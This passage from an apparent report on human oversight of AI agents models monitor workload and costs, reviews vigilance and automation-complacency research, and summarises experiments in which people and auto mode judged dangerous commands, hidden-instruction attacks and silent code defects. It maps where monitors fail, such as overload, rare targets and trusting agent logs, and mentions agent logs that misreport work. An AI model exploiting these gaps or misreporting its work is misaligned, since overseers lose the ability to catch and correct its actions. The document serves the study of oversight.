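With 40 agents, the delay is 1 / (30 − 13.07) hours, or about 3.5 minutes, including the two minutes the monitor spends on the alert itself. As more agents are added, the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast.

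| Agents | Alerts per hour | Share of monitor's time in use | Average time to a decision | Alerts taking over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5 | 22% | 2.6 minutes | 2% |
| 40 | 13.1 | 44% | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| 60 | 19.6 | 65% | 5.8 minutes | 18% |
| 80 | 26.1 | 87% | 15.5 minutes | 53% |
| 90 | 29.4 | 98% | 100 minutes | 91% |
| 92 | 30.1 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

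The limit of about 92 agents matches the fan-out formula: each agent raises an alert roughly every 184 minutes, and 184 divided by two is 92. The queue also shows that service becomes poor well before the limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, operators reach that level at about 64 agents.

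Whether a delay matters depends on how long the action can wait. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, uses the same kind of queue with several operators. It treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. In its example, a person has ten minutes to approve a purchase order of €50,000 or more before the system refuses it. One monitor with 80 agents would miss that deadline more than half the time. Refusing by default keeps the delay from causing harm, but legitimate purchases then fail because the monitor is busy.

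A company can increase the number of agents one person can watch by hiring a faster monitor, but better software would usually increase it more. Cutting the share of harmless actions that the software wrongly flags from 1% to 0.5% would raise the limit from about 92 agents to about 170.

### What the queue leaves out

The calculation assumes that a monitor handles the 80th alert of the day just like the first. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models how AI systems should pass work to people, acknowledges that it makes the same simplification by assuming that human reviewers are always right and never slow down as the backlog grows.

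Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, dropped that assumption in a simulation based on 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to 20%. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer received only 64% of all actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired. At 13 alerts an hour, the same reviewer would begin to decline within two hours and reach 20% after about five. Turan assumed this curve and did not fit it to data from real people, so the simulation shows that extra review can backfire but not at what workload it would.

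Alerts may also arrive in bursts. If a shared password expires and ten agents fail together, the monitor won't reach a decision on the last alert for about 20 minutes, even if the rest of the hour is quiet. Bad decisions also create more work. In *Queue & AI* (2026), errors that reviewers miss come back to them as complaints or repairs. If one alert in ten came back and took another two minutes, the limit would fall from 92 agents to 83.

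Agents add to the monitor's load by asking questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. A coding agent that asks about something it could have found in the project's files may delay another agent whose question only the person can answer. A monitor who handles questions as well as alerts could therefore watch fewer agents than the table suggests.

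Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agents' opacity and their delegation of work to other agents give the operator more to supervise and less time to intervene. They did not measure either effect.

At 40 agents the monitor still has about 34 minutes free in each hour, which they could use to look for harmful actions that the alert missed. There are 0.12 of these an hour, or about one per eight-hour shift, among some 1,187 unflagged actions an hour. A monitor who read one action every ten seconds could read about 200 in each hour's free time, and would find a harmful one roughly every 49 hours, even if they recognised it at once. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain this kind of watching. Reading selected actions, such as all large payments, would be a better use of the time.

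### What a caught harm costs

Suppose the monitor costs $60 an hour, or $1.50 for each of the 40 agents. The cost of each harm caught is

hourly cost / (harmful actions per hour × alert's hit rate × monitor's hit rate)

If the monitor recognises 80% of the harmful actions that the alert flags, the cost per harmful action prevented is 60 / (1.2 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about $69. At 20%, it is about $278. Both costs are low if the action would have deleted a customer database, but high if it would only have produced a badly formatted spreadsheet.

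Doubling the number of agents per monitor to 80 would halve the cost of each catch from $69 to about $35, as long as the monitor still recognised 80% of flagged harms. If the heavier load cut that to 40%, each catch would cost $69 again, and harmful actions getting through would rise from about 0.3 an hour to 1.5. Hospital researchers have measured how a similar increase in load affects people who watch heart monitors.

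Agents can run all night, which makes the monitoring post more expensive. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or sickness. At $60 an hour, the post costs about $526,000 a year. If only five agents run overnight, each harm caught during those hours costs about $556, even with a monitor who recognises 80% of harms.

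The post pays for itself if

extra harms stopped × average loss avoided per harm > cost of the post

"Extra" in this condition excludes harms that users would have stopped themselves. If users would have stopped half of the harms the monitor catches, the monitor's contribution is half as large and each additional catch costs $139 instead of $69. The condition also counts only losses that the monitor's decision comes early enough to prevent. A fuller calculation would subtract the cost of delaying or wrongly stopping sound work.

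The company could also block every flagged action automatically instead of employing a monitor. In the example, that would stop 1.08 harmful actions an hour, while a monitor who recognises 80% of them would stop only 0.86 and mistakenly release the rest. But the monitor would also let through about 12 harmless actions an hour that automatic blocking would stop. If the monitor is paid $60 an hour, each of those actions costs $5 to rescue, plus the losses from the harmful actions released. A monitor is therefore worth hiring if blocking harmless work is expensive and releasing harmful actions is fairly cheap, or if the monitor is very accurate. Companies usually hire monitors for nearly the opposite reason, which is that harmful actions are expensive.

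### When two checkers are better than one

A monitor who sees only flagged actions cannot catch the harmful ones that the alert misses. In the example, the two together stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful actions. To stop more harm than the software alone, the monitor has to examine actions independently of the software, so that each can stop actions the other misses.

Suppose that the software misses a share m1 of harmful actions and the monitor misses a share m2. If their errors are independent, they both miss

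m1 × m2

If the software misses 10% of harmful actions (m1) and the human monitor misses 20% (m2), only 2% would escape both, provided the misses are independent. Independence means that the monitor is no more likely to miss an action because the software missed it. In general, the joint miss rate is m1 multiplied by the monitor's miss rate *on the actions that the software missed*. If the monitor misses all of those, 10% of harmful actions get through, the same as with the software alone.

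Two checkers' errors often overlap because some problems are hard for everyone. If 90% of harmful actions are so obvious that both checkers always catch them, and the other 10% are so subtle that both always miss them, each checker has a miss rate of 10%. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss the same 1% of harmful actions, but they actually miss the same 10%. Errors also overlap if both checkers rely on the agent's summary of what it did, or if each is less careful because the other is there. Laboratory experiments with pairs of people have tested that last possibility.

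Anthropic's experiment suggests that people and software miss some of the same dangerous commands. If their errors were independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, but they caught only six. A company that plans to add a human monitor should therefore measure how often people catch the errors its software misses, since the share of all errors they catch may be much higher.

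### When to take back control

The calculations so far assume a constant rate of harm, but one error by an agent can lead to another. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misinterpret the result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much to delegate when incidents cluster this way.

In the model, a project is at any moment either under the control of an autonomous AI or under the direction of a person with AI assistance. The expected rate of incidents is a baseline plus a contribution from each past incident, and that contribution fades with time:

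current incident rate = baseline + sum of the fading effects of past incidents

A controller sees the incidents and repeatedly decides how thoroughly to check the AI's work while the person is in charge, and how urgently to hand over or take back control. The controller aims to maximise the project's value after subtracting the costs of labour, checking, instability and each handover. A sensible controller takes over after a run of errors and delegates again once the effect of those errors has faded.

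Yan and colleagues found that past incidents helped to predict later ones in two sets of agent records, although one of the tests relied on only 52 incidents with provisional labels. They then trained a controller in a simulated project, where it scored better than keeping either the AI or the person in charge throughout.

The worthwhile amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. In projects that began under AI control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time when incidents had half the baseline tendency to trigger others, 46% at the baseline and 74% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the person's fixed cost from 25% below its baseline to 25% above it reduced their share of the time from 76% to 14%. Higher handover fees made the controller more likely to stay with whichever had started in charge, the person or the AI.

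A dedicated monitor can use Yan and colleagues' idea that an agent that has just made a mistake deserves more attention than one with a clean recent record. But they assume that the controller learns of every incident promptly, and they leave detection delays to future work, although silent errors are among the main reasons for wanting a monitor. They also assume that checking makes later incidents less likely and that the person does not tire or grow complacent. Control changes hands at a random moment, which the controller can bring forward but not set exactly, so the model has no emergency stop.

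The person in the model also does the project's work after taking over, as a user-overseer would. A dedicated monitor would have to stop the agent or find someone to take on the task. The model also has only one project, so it leaves out the loss of oversight when a monitor turns away from 39 other agents to deal with one.

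## Laboratory experiments on watching automation, alone and in pairs

The cost of each harm caught depends heavily on how often a monitor recognises a harmful action, and the examples with 40 agents used assumed rates of 80% or 20%. Psychologists have measured such rates in laboratories since the 1940s, first with people watching simple displays and later with people watching machines that were usually right. Some participants only watched, as a dedicated monitor does. Others did several tasks at once, as user-overseers do, or shared the watching with a partner.

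### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more submarines as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a review for the US National Research Council. Noyes adds in a history of the subject that radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts.

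Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step a second. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, about 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for two hours without a break.

Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored detection. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply after the call, although waiting for it had made them worse overall. Telling people in advance that one period would be especially dangerous made no difference.

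Later experiments found the same decline in most vigilance tasks, though its size varied. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75% over a session, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to just above 50%. The National Research Council chapter cites an analysis in which the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Teichner's earlier analysis of 37 studies (1972) found that detection depended mainly on how well people did at the start and on the nature of the signal.

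A monitor could still be worth employing if their detection rate fell from 85% to 75%. In the example with 40 agents, the cost of each harm caught would rise from about $65 to $74. A monitor who recognises few harmful actions even when fresh is a bigger risk to a company.

The US Army paid for one of the broadest early studies, *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963), which reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees sat in soundproof booths facing a circle of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, and they pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light.

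Paying trainees helped only briefly. Trainees who gained 20 cents for each detection and lost 20 cents for each miss did better than unpaid trainees for the first 20 minutes of an hour-long session, but no better after that. When the payments stopped, they did worse than trainees who had never been paid. Visits from a superior worked better. When a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant entered the booth about four times in 135 minutes and pointed out any misses, trainees detected more throughout. The visitor's rank made no clear difference.

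Detection also depended on the display. Trainees caught 94.9% of signals when a needle swung clearly to one side, compared with 82.2% when a lamp failed to light. Bergum and Lehr concluded that detection declines little or not at all over time when signals are obvious, which suggests that a company could help its monitor by making dangerous actions easier to see.

Experiments with several displays are closer to the work of watching many agents, but their results conflict. One researcher had people watch three displays at once and found a decline in performance from the first signal. Other researchers used between six and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their participants missed signals throughout. The National Research Council chapter calls the disagreement perplexing. It reports more consistent evidence that people detect fewer signals when harmless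 events occur more often, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Giving a monitor more agents to watch increases the pace of events.

### Why detection falls

Psychologists disagree about the cause. According to resource theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues, in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, as this theory predicts. Rival theories, described in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026), hold that watching demands too little, so people start to respond automatically or their thoughts drift elsewhere.

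Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the idea that people withdraw effort. They asked participants about workload and stress in two kinds of vigilance task, and concluded that the watching was effortful. But boredom can make a task tiring, and people can work hard to attend to something they find pointless.

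According to a compromise called resource-control theory, the supply of attention stays the same but people become less able to direct it, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022), vigilance and executive control declined together, as the theory predicts. Other researchers treat the decline in vigilance as a choice that people make by continually weighing the value of the task against whatever else they could think about. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. They expect no single explanation to prevail, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

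For an employer, it may be more useful to know what kind of error increases. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell problems from harmless events, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they want before they report a problem, called their criterion. Sensitivity is calculated from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table uses invented figures to show three ways a monitor's hit rate can fall by about the same amount.

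| State of the monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| Wants more evidence before reporting | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| Less able to tell harmful from harmless | 69% | 2.3% | 2.5 |
| Not looking for a fifth of the time | 67% | 1.8% | 2.5 |

With 1,200 actions an hour, the monitor who wants more evidence makes about seven false alarms an hour instead of 27. That monitor is just as perceptive as before, and an employer who finds the change too harmful can ask them to report more doubtful cases. The monitor who isn't looking needs a shorter spell at the screen. But these lapses in attention produce almost the same numbers as a loss of sensitivity, which is one reason researchers argued for decades about which they were seeing.

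Recent work points more to criterion shifts and lapses than to a loss of sensitivity. One 2021 analysis also found a loss of sensitivity, but when other researchers applied its method to a larger set of data, they found lapses instead of that loss. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues that also found changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think a loss of sensitivity may occur in some tasks.

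A criterion shift may come from learning. Participants usually begin by expecting more signals than they get, and an analysis of 30 studies found that many of them gradually matched their number of reports to the number of signals. A new agent monitor who expects trouble every few minutes would probably adjust in the same way.

### Rare problems

Rare targets are easy to miss even in a short search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for objects in pictures and varied how often a target was present. When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or lower. In the example with 40 agents, about 8% of the alerts concerned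 harmful actions, so prevalence is below 10% even in a queue of alerts.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the 100 X-rays as a single set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work and about 12% in the later session. The images were the same, so the difference must come from the setting, and the most obvious change in setting was how rare cancer was. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

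When targets become rare, searchers want more evidence before they call something a target, and they may give up sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) studied the first change in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, using 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They describe a consistent finding, supported by an earlier meta-analysis, that rarity mostly shifts searchers' criterion for calling something a target, rather than their sensitivity.

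Feedback can strengthen the effect. People who are told whether each decision was correct soon learn that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer. In some experiments on road hazards and on blood cells, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. People who monitor agents hear complaints about false alarms at once but may never learn of the errors they missed. This uneven feedback seems likely to make them more reluctant to intervene, though these experiments did not test that.

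### Watching a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants did all the checking themselves, but a monitor of agents will usually have software that does some of it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people in a similar position. Forty participants each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a moving target by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated system checked the gauges for malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed.

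For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions in every ten-minute period, either 9 of 16 (56%) or 14 of 16 (88%). For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation was constant detected about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation kept switching.

One version of the constant-reliability automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so the participants cannot simply have been responding to good performance. They may have settled into a routine because nothing prompted them to reconsider it. A change in reliability every ten minutes would have kept reminding them that the automation could fail.

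Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability changed. This is the best laboratory evidence for using a dedicated monitor. It suggests that people neglected the gauges because tracking and fuel management needed their attention, and that removing those tasks was enough to end the neglect, at least for half an hour.

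Two things limit how far this result applies to monitoring agents. First, failures were much more frequent in the experiment. Even the better automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, which is 100 times the 0.12 harmful actions an hour that the alert missed in the example with 40 agents. Second, the number of agents matters. A monitor of 40 agents has no separate work to finish, but the other 39 agents compete for attention with whichever one is going wrong, much as the tracking and fuel tasks competed with the gauges. A dedicated monitor with a few agents would resemble the participants who only watched gauges, but one with 40 may be closer to those who missed two-thirds of the failures.

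Later research found complacency in experts as well. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996) that people monitored automation better when the system sometimes handed the automated task back to them. This supports Bainbridge's advice to give operators a period of hands-on control, but a dedicated monitor has no share of the task to take back.

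### A single failure and a long quiet watch

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once, either early or late in a 30-minute session. More people caught the early failure than the late one, and people with several tasks did worse than those who only had to watch the automated system. This weakens the encouraging result from 1993, because it suggests that attention can fade within half an hour when failures are too rare to keep people checking.

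A half-hour session is also much shorter than a work shift. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings and colleagues, 2013), people supervised simulated drones for four hours. The software planned the drones' work, sometimes badly, and needed a decision from the person only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time.

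But distraction did not always ruin their performance. The best participant paid attention for most of the session, while the runner-up was distracted for nearly a third of it but returned to the drones at regular intervals and scored only 1% lower. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Periodic checks seem to be enough if problems can wait a few minutes and the system signals when it needs help. Neither condition holds when an agent is copying customer records to the wrong place without raising an alert.

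Professional pilots have similar difficulties. In *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler studied airline pilots monitoring a simulated flight under automatic control. Other flight duties and interruptions made the pilots miss things. Without these, the pilots often began to daydream and missed things for that reason. A dedicated monitor would have no other duties and perhaps fewer interruptions, but would have more time to daydream.

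### Whether it is rational to check rarely

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to how researchers had been using the word "complacency". A person watching several things should look less often at the ones that rarely fail. Someone who does this will occasionally miss a failure, just as a sensible driver who checks the mirror every few seconds will sometimes miss a car that appears between checks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that someone was complacent. To prove that, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

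A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose that a monitor checks an agent every T minutes and each check costs c. The agent starts doing harm at an average rate of r times a minute, and each harm costs L for every minute that it continues. Since harm begins on average halfway between two checks, it lasts for T/2 minutes, and the total cost per minute is

c/T + rLT/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest when

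T = √(2c / rL)

Suppose a check costs $1, harm begins once every ten hours, and each minute of harm costs $12. The monitor should then check every ten minutes. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to 20 minutes, and harm lasts ten minutes on average instead of five, even though the monitor is checking as often as they should.

The model also shows why a monitor with many agents may look complacent. If a check takes one minute, a monitor with 40 such agents can check each one only every 40 minutes, even without a pause. That is two or four times the best interval, because there are too few monitors for the number of agents.

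Researchers answered the objection by measuring what people checked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 24 people a simulated process plant and software that diagnosed its faults. Participants could open readings to verify each diagnosis, and the researchers knew which readings a proper verification required. On average, participants opened too few. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had been checking least. Participants who had seen the software fail a few times in training checked more.

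This reply shows that under-checking happens, but it applies most clearly where a complete check has a known list of steps, and an agent's work seldom comes with one. Monitors may also judge the right interval poorly, because it depends on the agent's failure rate, which they learn mostly by checking. A monitor who checks little has no good way to find out that the rate has risen. The monitor also makes the effort of each check while the company or its customers bear the harm, so a monitor may rationally check less often than is good for everyone else.

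### Whether a second watcher helps

A dedicated monitor would usually be a second watcher, because users would still see some of what their agents do. Bergum and Lehr tested pairs with the red lamps for 90 minutes. Fourteen trainees watched alone, 14 watched in pairs but could not talk about the signals, and 14 watched in pairs and could talk about anything. The researchers gave each pair in the last group a single combined score.

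Those pairs detected a high share of signals for the whole 90 minutes, while trainees who watched alone got worse after the first half-hour. Trainees who had company but could not discuss signals did not do significantly better than those who were alone, so the benefit seems to come mainly from combining two people's detections. Pairs do better partly because two people have two chances to notice each failure. Two trainees in separate booths might have done as well, but the experiment did not test this.

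Adding a second person helps less if both perform poorly at the same time. In two further experiments, pairs sat together but responded separately, and the partners' scores were strongly correlated, at 0.71 and 0.77 (1 is a perfect correlation). The experimenters ruled out cheating. They thought that something about how the partners interacted affected their scores, so it mattered who sat with whom. With scores this closely linked, multiplying two people's miss rates would underestimate how many problems the pair misses.

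Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, compared two-person student crews with people working alone on a flight simulation with automated aids. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid had not reported and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, repeated the test with professional pilots and again found that a second person did not protect crews from these errors.

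In those studies both people could see the same aid, and it may have misled them both. Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Domeinski, Dorothee Cymek and colleagues in Berlin studied another cause, social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share responsibility for a result. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people cross-check an automated system either alone or with a partner who was responsible for the same checks. Those with a partner checked less, so two people together found no more of the automation's failures than one person did alone.

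People can also look without paying full attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The pictures were blurred until the person moved a cursor over them, so the researchers could record where each person looked. The two groups searched about the same amount of each board and took about the same time. But late in the experiment, after building up a good record, the robot missed five defects. The people working with it found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

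The robot's human partners caught 66% of the defects it had missed, compared with 84% for people who had no robot to rely on. A log of the partners' work would still have looked fine. The experiment matches the order in which a monitor of agents would normally work, with the software checking first and the person second.

Searching in pairs did not help people find rare targets either. Wolfe and colleagues tried it as one of seven ways to reduce misses. The only one that worked was mixing in short periods with many targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that a second reader is a strong enough safeguard that inserting extra test cases did not improve on it.

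Some conditions reduce loafing. Karau and Williams combined 78 studies in *Social Loafing: A Meta-Analytic Review and Theoretical Integration* (1993) and found that people loafed less when somebody could evaluate their individual contribution and when the task meant something to them. They also worked harder if they expected their partner to do badly. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. The supervised trainees in Bergum and Lehr's booths fit this pattern, because an officer pointed out each person's own misses.

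A company can use these conditions to keep a monitor and a user from leaving the checking to each other. For example, it could make only the monitor accountable for payments to new recipients and record what each person missed. It could also have two monitors watch 20 agents each instead of jointly watching 40. This costs the same, and neither monitor can assume that a colleague is looking.

### From lamps and gauges to agents' work

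The log of an agent's actions stays on the screen, whereas a skip in a clock test is gone a second later. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between medical screening, where an image remains in view until the reader moves on, and vigilance experiments. A monitor whose mind wanders for ten seconds can go back and reread the log, so short lapses should be less harmful than in Mackworth's experiment, provided that software is holding the action. Keeping the log in view does not help a monitor who reads a line and wrongly judges it harmless, and the rarity of targets caused many misses in X-rays that also stayed in view.

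Judging an agent's work is harder than noticing an unlit lamp. Everyone in Bergum and Lehr's experiment knew what a signal looked like, but whether an agent's command is dangerous can depend on what the user wanted and where a file will end up. Klein and Feltmate cite a meta-analysis which found that monitors' sensitivity starts lower and declines more steeply on more demanding tasks. The hit rates of 70% to 85% from simple displays are therefore probably too optimistic for monitoring agents, even for trained staff at the start of a shift.

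Training could improve monitors' performance. In one experiment described in the National Research Council chapter, people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until they could do it almost without effort, and their performance then held steady throughout the session. Such training may help with agent errors that always look alike, such as a payment to an account that has never received one before. But software can catch many of these errors, and a company would want its human monitor for the unfamiliar ones.

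The radiologists and airline pilots showed similar weaknesses to the students, even though they had far more at stake than students in a short experiment. Real stakes may reduce errors, but they do not eliminate them.

Laboratory experiments are least informative about how monitoring changes over long periods. Participants in the gauge experiment formed their habits within 20 minutes, and the longest drone session lasted four hours. A monitor of agents might watch the same system for a year and see it make two serious mistakes. Over that year, the monitor could learn where the agent tends to fail, which no participant had time to do, or stop expecting it to fail at all.

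## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to test how well people oversee AI agents, rather than lamps, gauges and simulated drones. The faults in these experiments resemble ones a company would worry about, such as a destructive command or a bill that leaves out refunds. However, nearly all participants were users checking agents working for them, so the results apply only indirectly to dedicated monitors.

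### One dangerous command among routine requests

In the largest of these experiments, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each among routine permission requests. The company published the experiment in August 2026, a week before it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. Anthropic had changed only the wording on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour.

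The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Their decisions differed on 806 commands, and auto mode's decision was correct for 800 of them.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode did equally well throughout a session, while the testers' hit rate fell from about 17% to about 5%.

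Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little reason to read each request because they had coding work to finish and nothing of their own at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. It gives a hit rate for each side but no matching false alarm rate, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%.

Two outside firms also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave auto mode more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It had therefore missed some attacks because it lacked context, as a person watching 40 agents often would too. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to trick Anthropic's models with instructions hidden in material that the agents read. No attempt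 succeeded with auto mode on, but fewer than 0.1% succeeded against the models without any safeguards, so this test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on busy users to approve commands one at a time, but much weaker evidence about dedicated monitors, because none of the testers had monitoring as their only job.

### Faults that give no sign

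*Looks Fine to Me* tested a case in which an agent's finished code looked correct and passed the available checks. This is harder to oversee than a dangerous command, which at least appears on the screen before it runs.

Each of the 36 participants knew some Python programming and completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one visibly failed the automatic checks, and one passed the checks but broke a requirement (a silent defect). The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

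Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In all but six of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not understand what it meant.

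The researchers also tracked participants' eyes with glasses and measured their heart rate and breathing with watches, but none of these measurements reliably predicted who would find a defect. Across all participants, those who found one fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute. But the 16 people who found one defect and missed another fixed their gaze on more points per minute when they found a defect than when they missed one.

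Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged monitors by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the less effective ones.

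Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that a company could not fill the monitor's job with people who know the agents well but have never done the work.

Performance improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better aimed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and some came from suspicion. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". A dedicated monitor could get the same kind of feedback from planted errors. The benefit might be smaller at work, though,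 because silent defects made up a third of the experiment's tasks and would be far rarer in a good agent's output.

Suspicion may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, so this finding is tentative. If it holds up, a monitor whose agents are nearly always right would seldom be suspicious enough to find silent defects.

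Detection also varied greatly with the type of defect. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. No single detection rate describes how well people oversee agents, and the choice of defects in an experiment can make them look good or bad at it.

### Whether a better display helps

Agents leave long records of what they did, and better displays might help people read them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants. The participants all worked for one large technology company.

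In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Usually this was because the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only half of the participants affected noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that held only two, and the participant believed the log. A monitor who worked mainly from logs could easily make the same mistake.

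The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks. But participants' explanations are consistent with it, as they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

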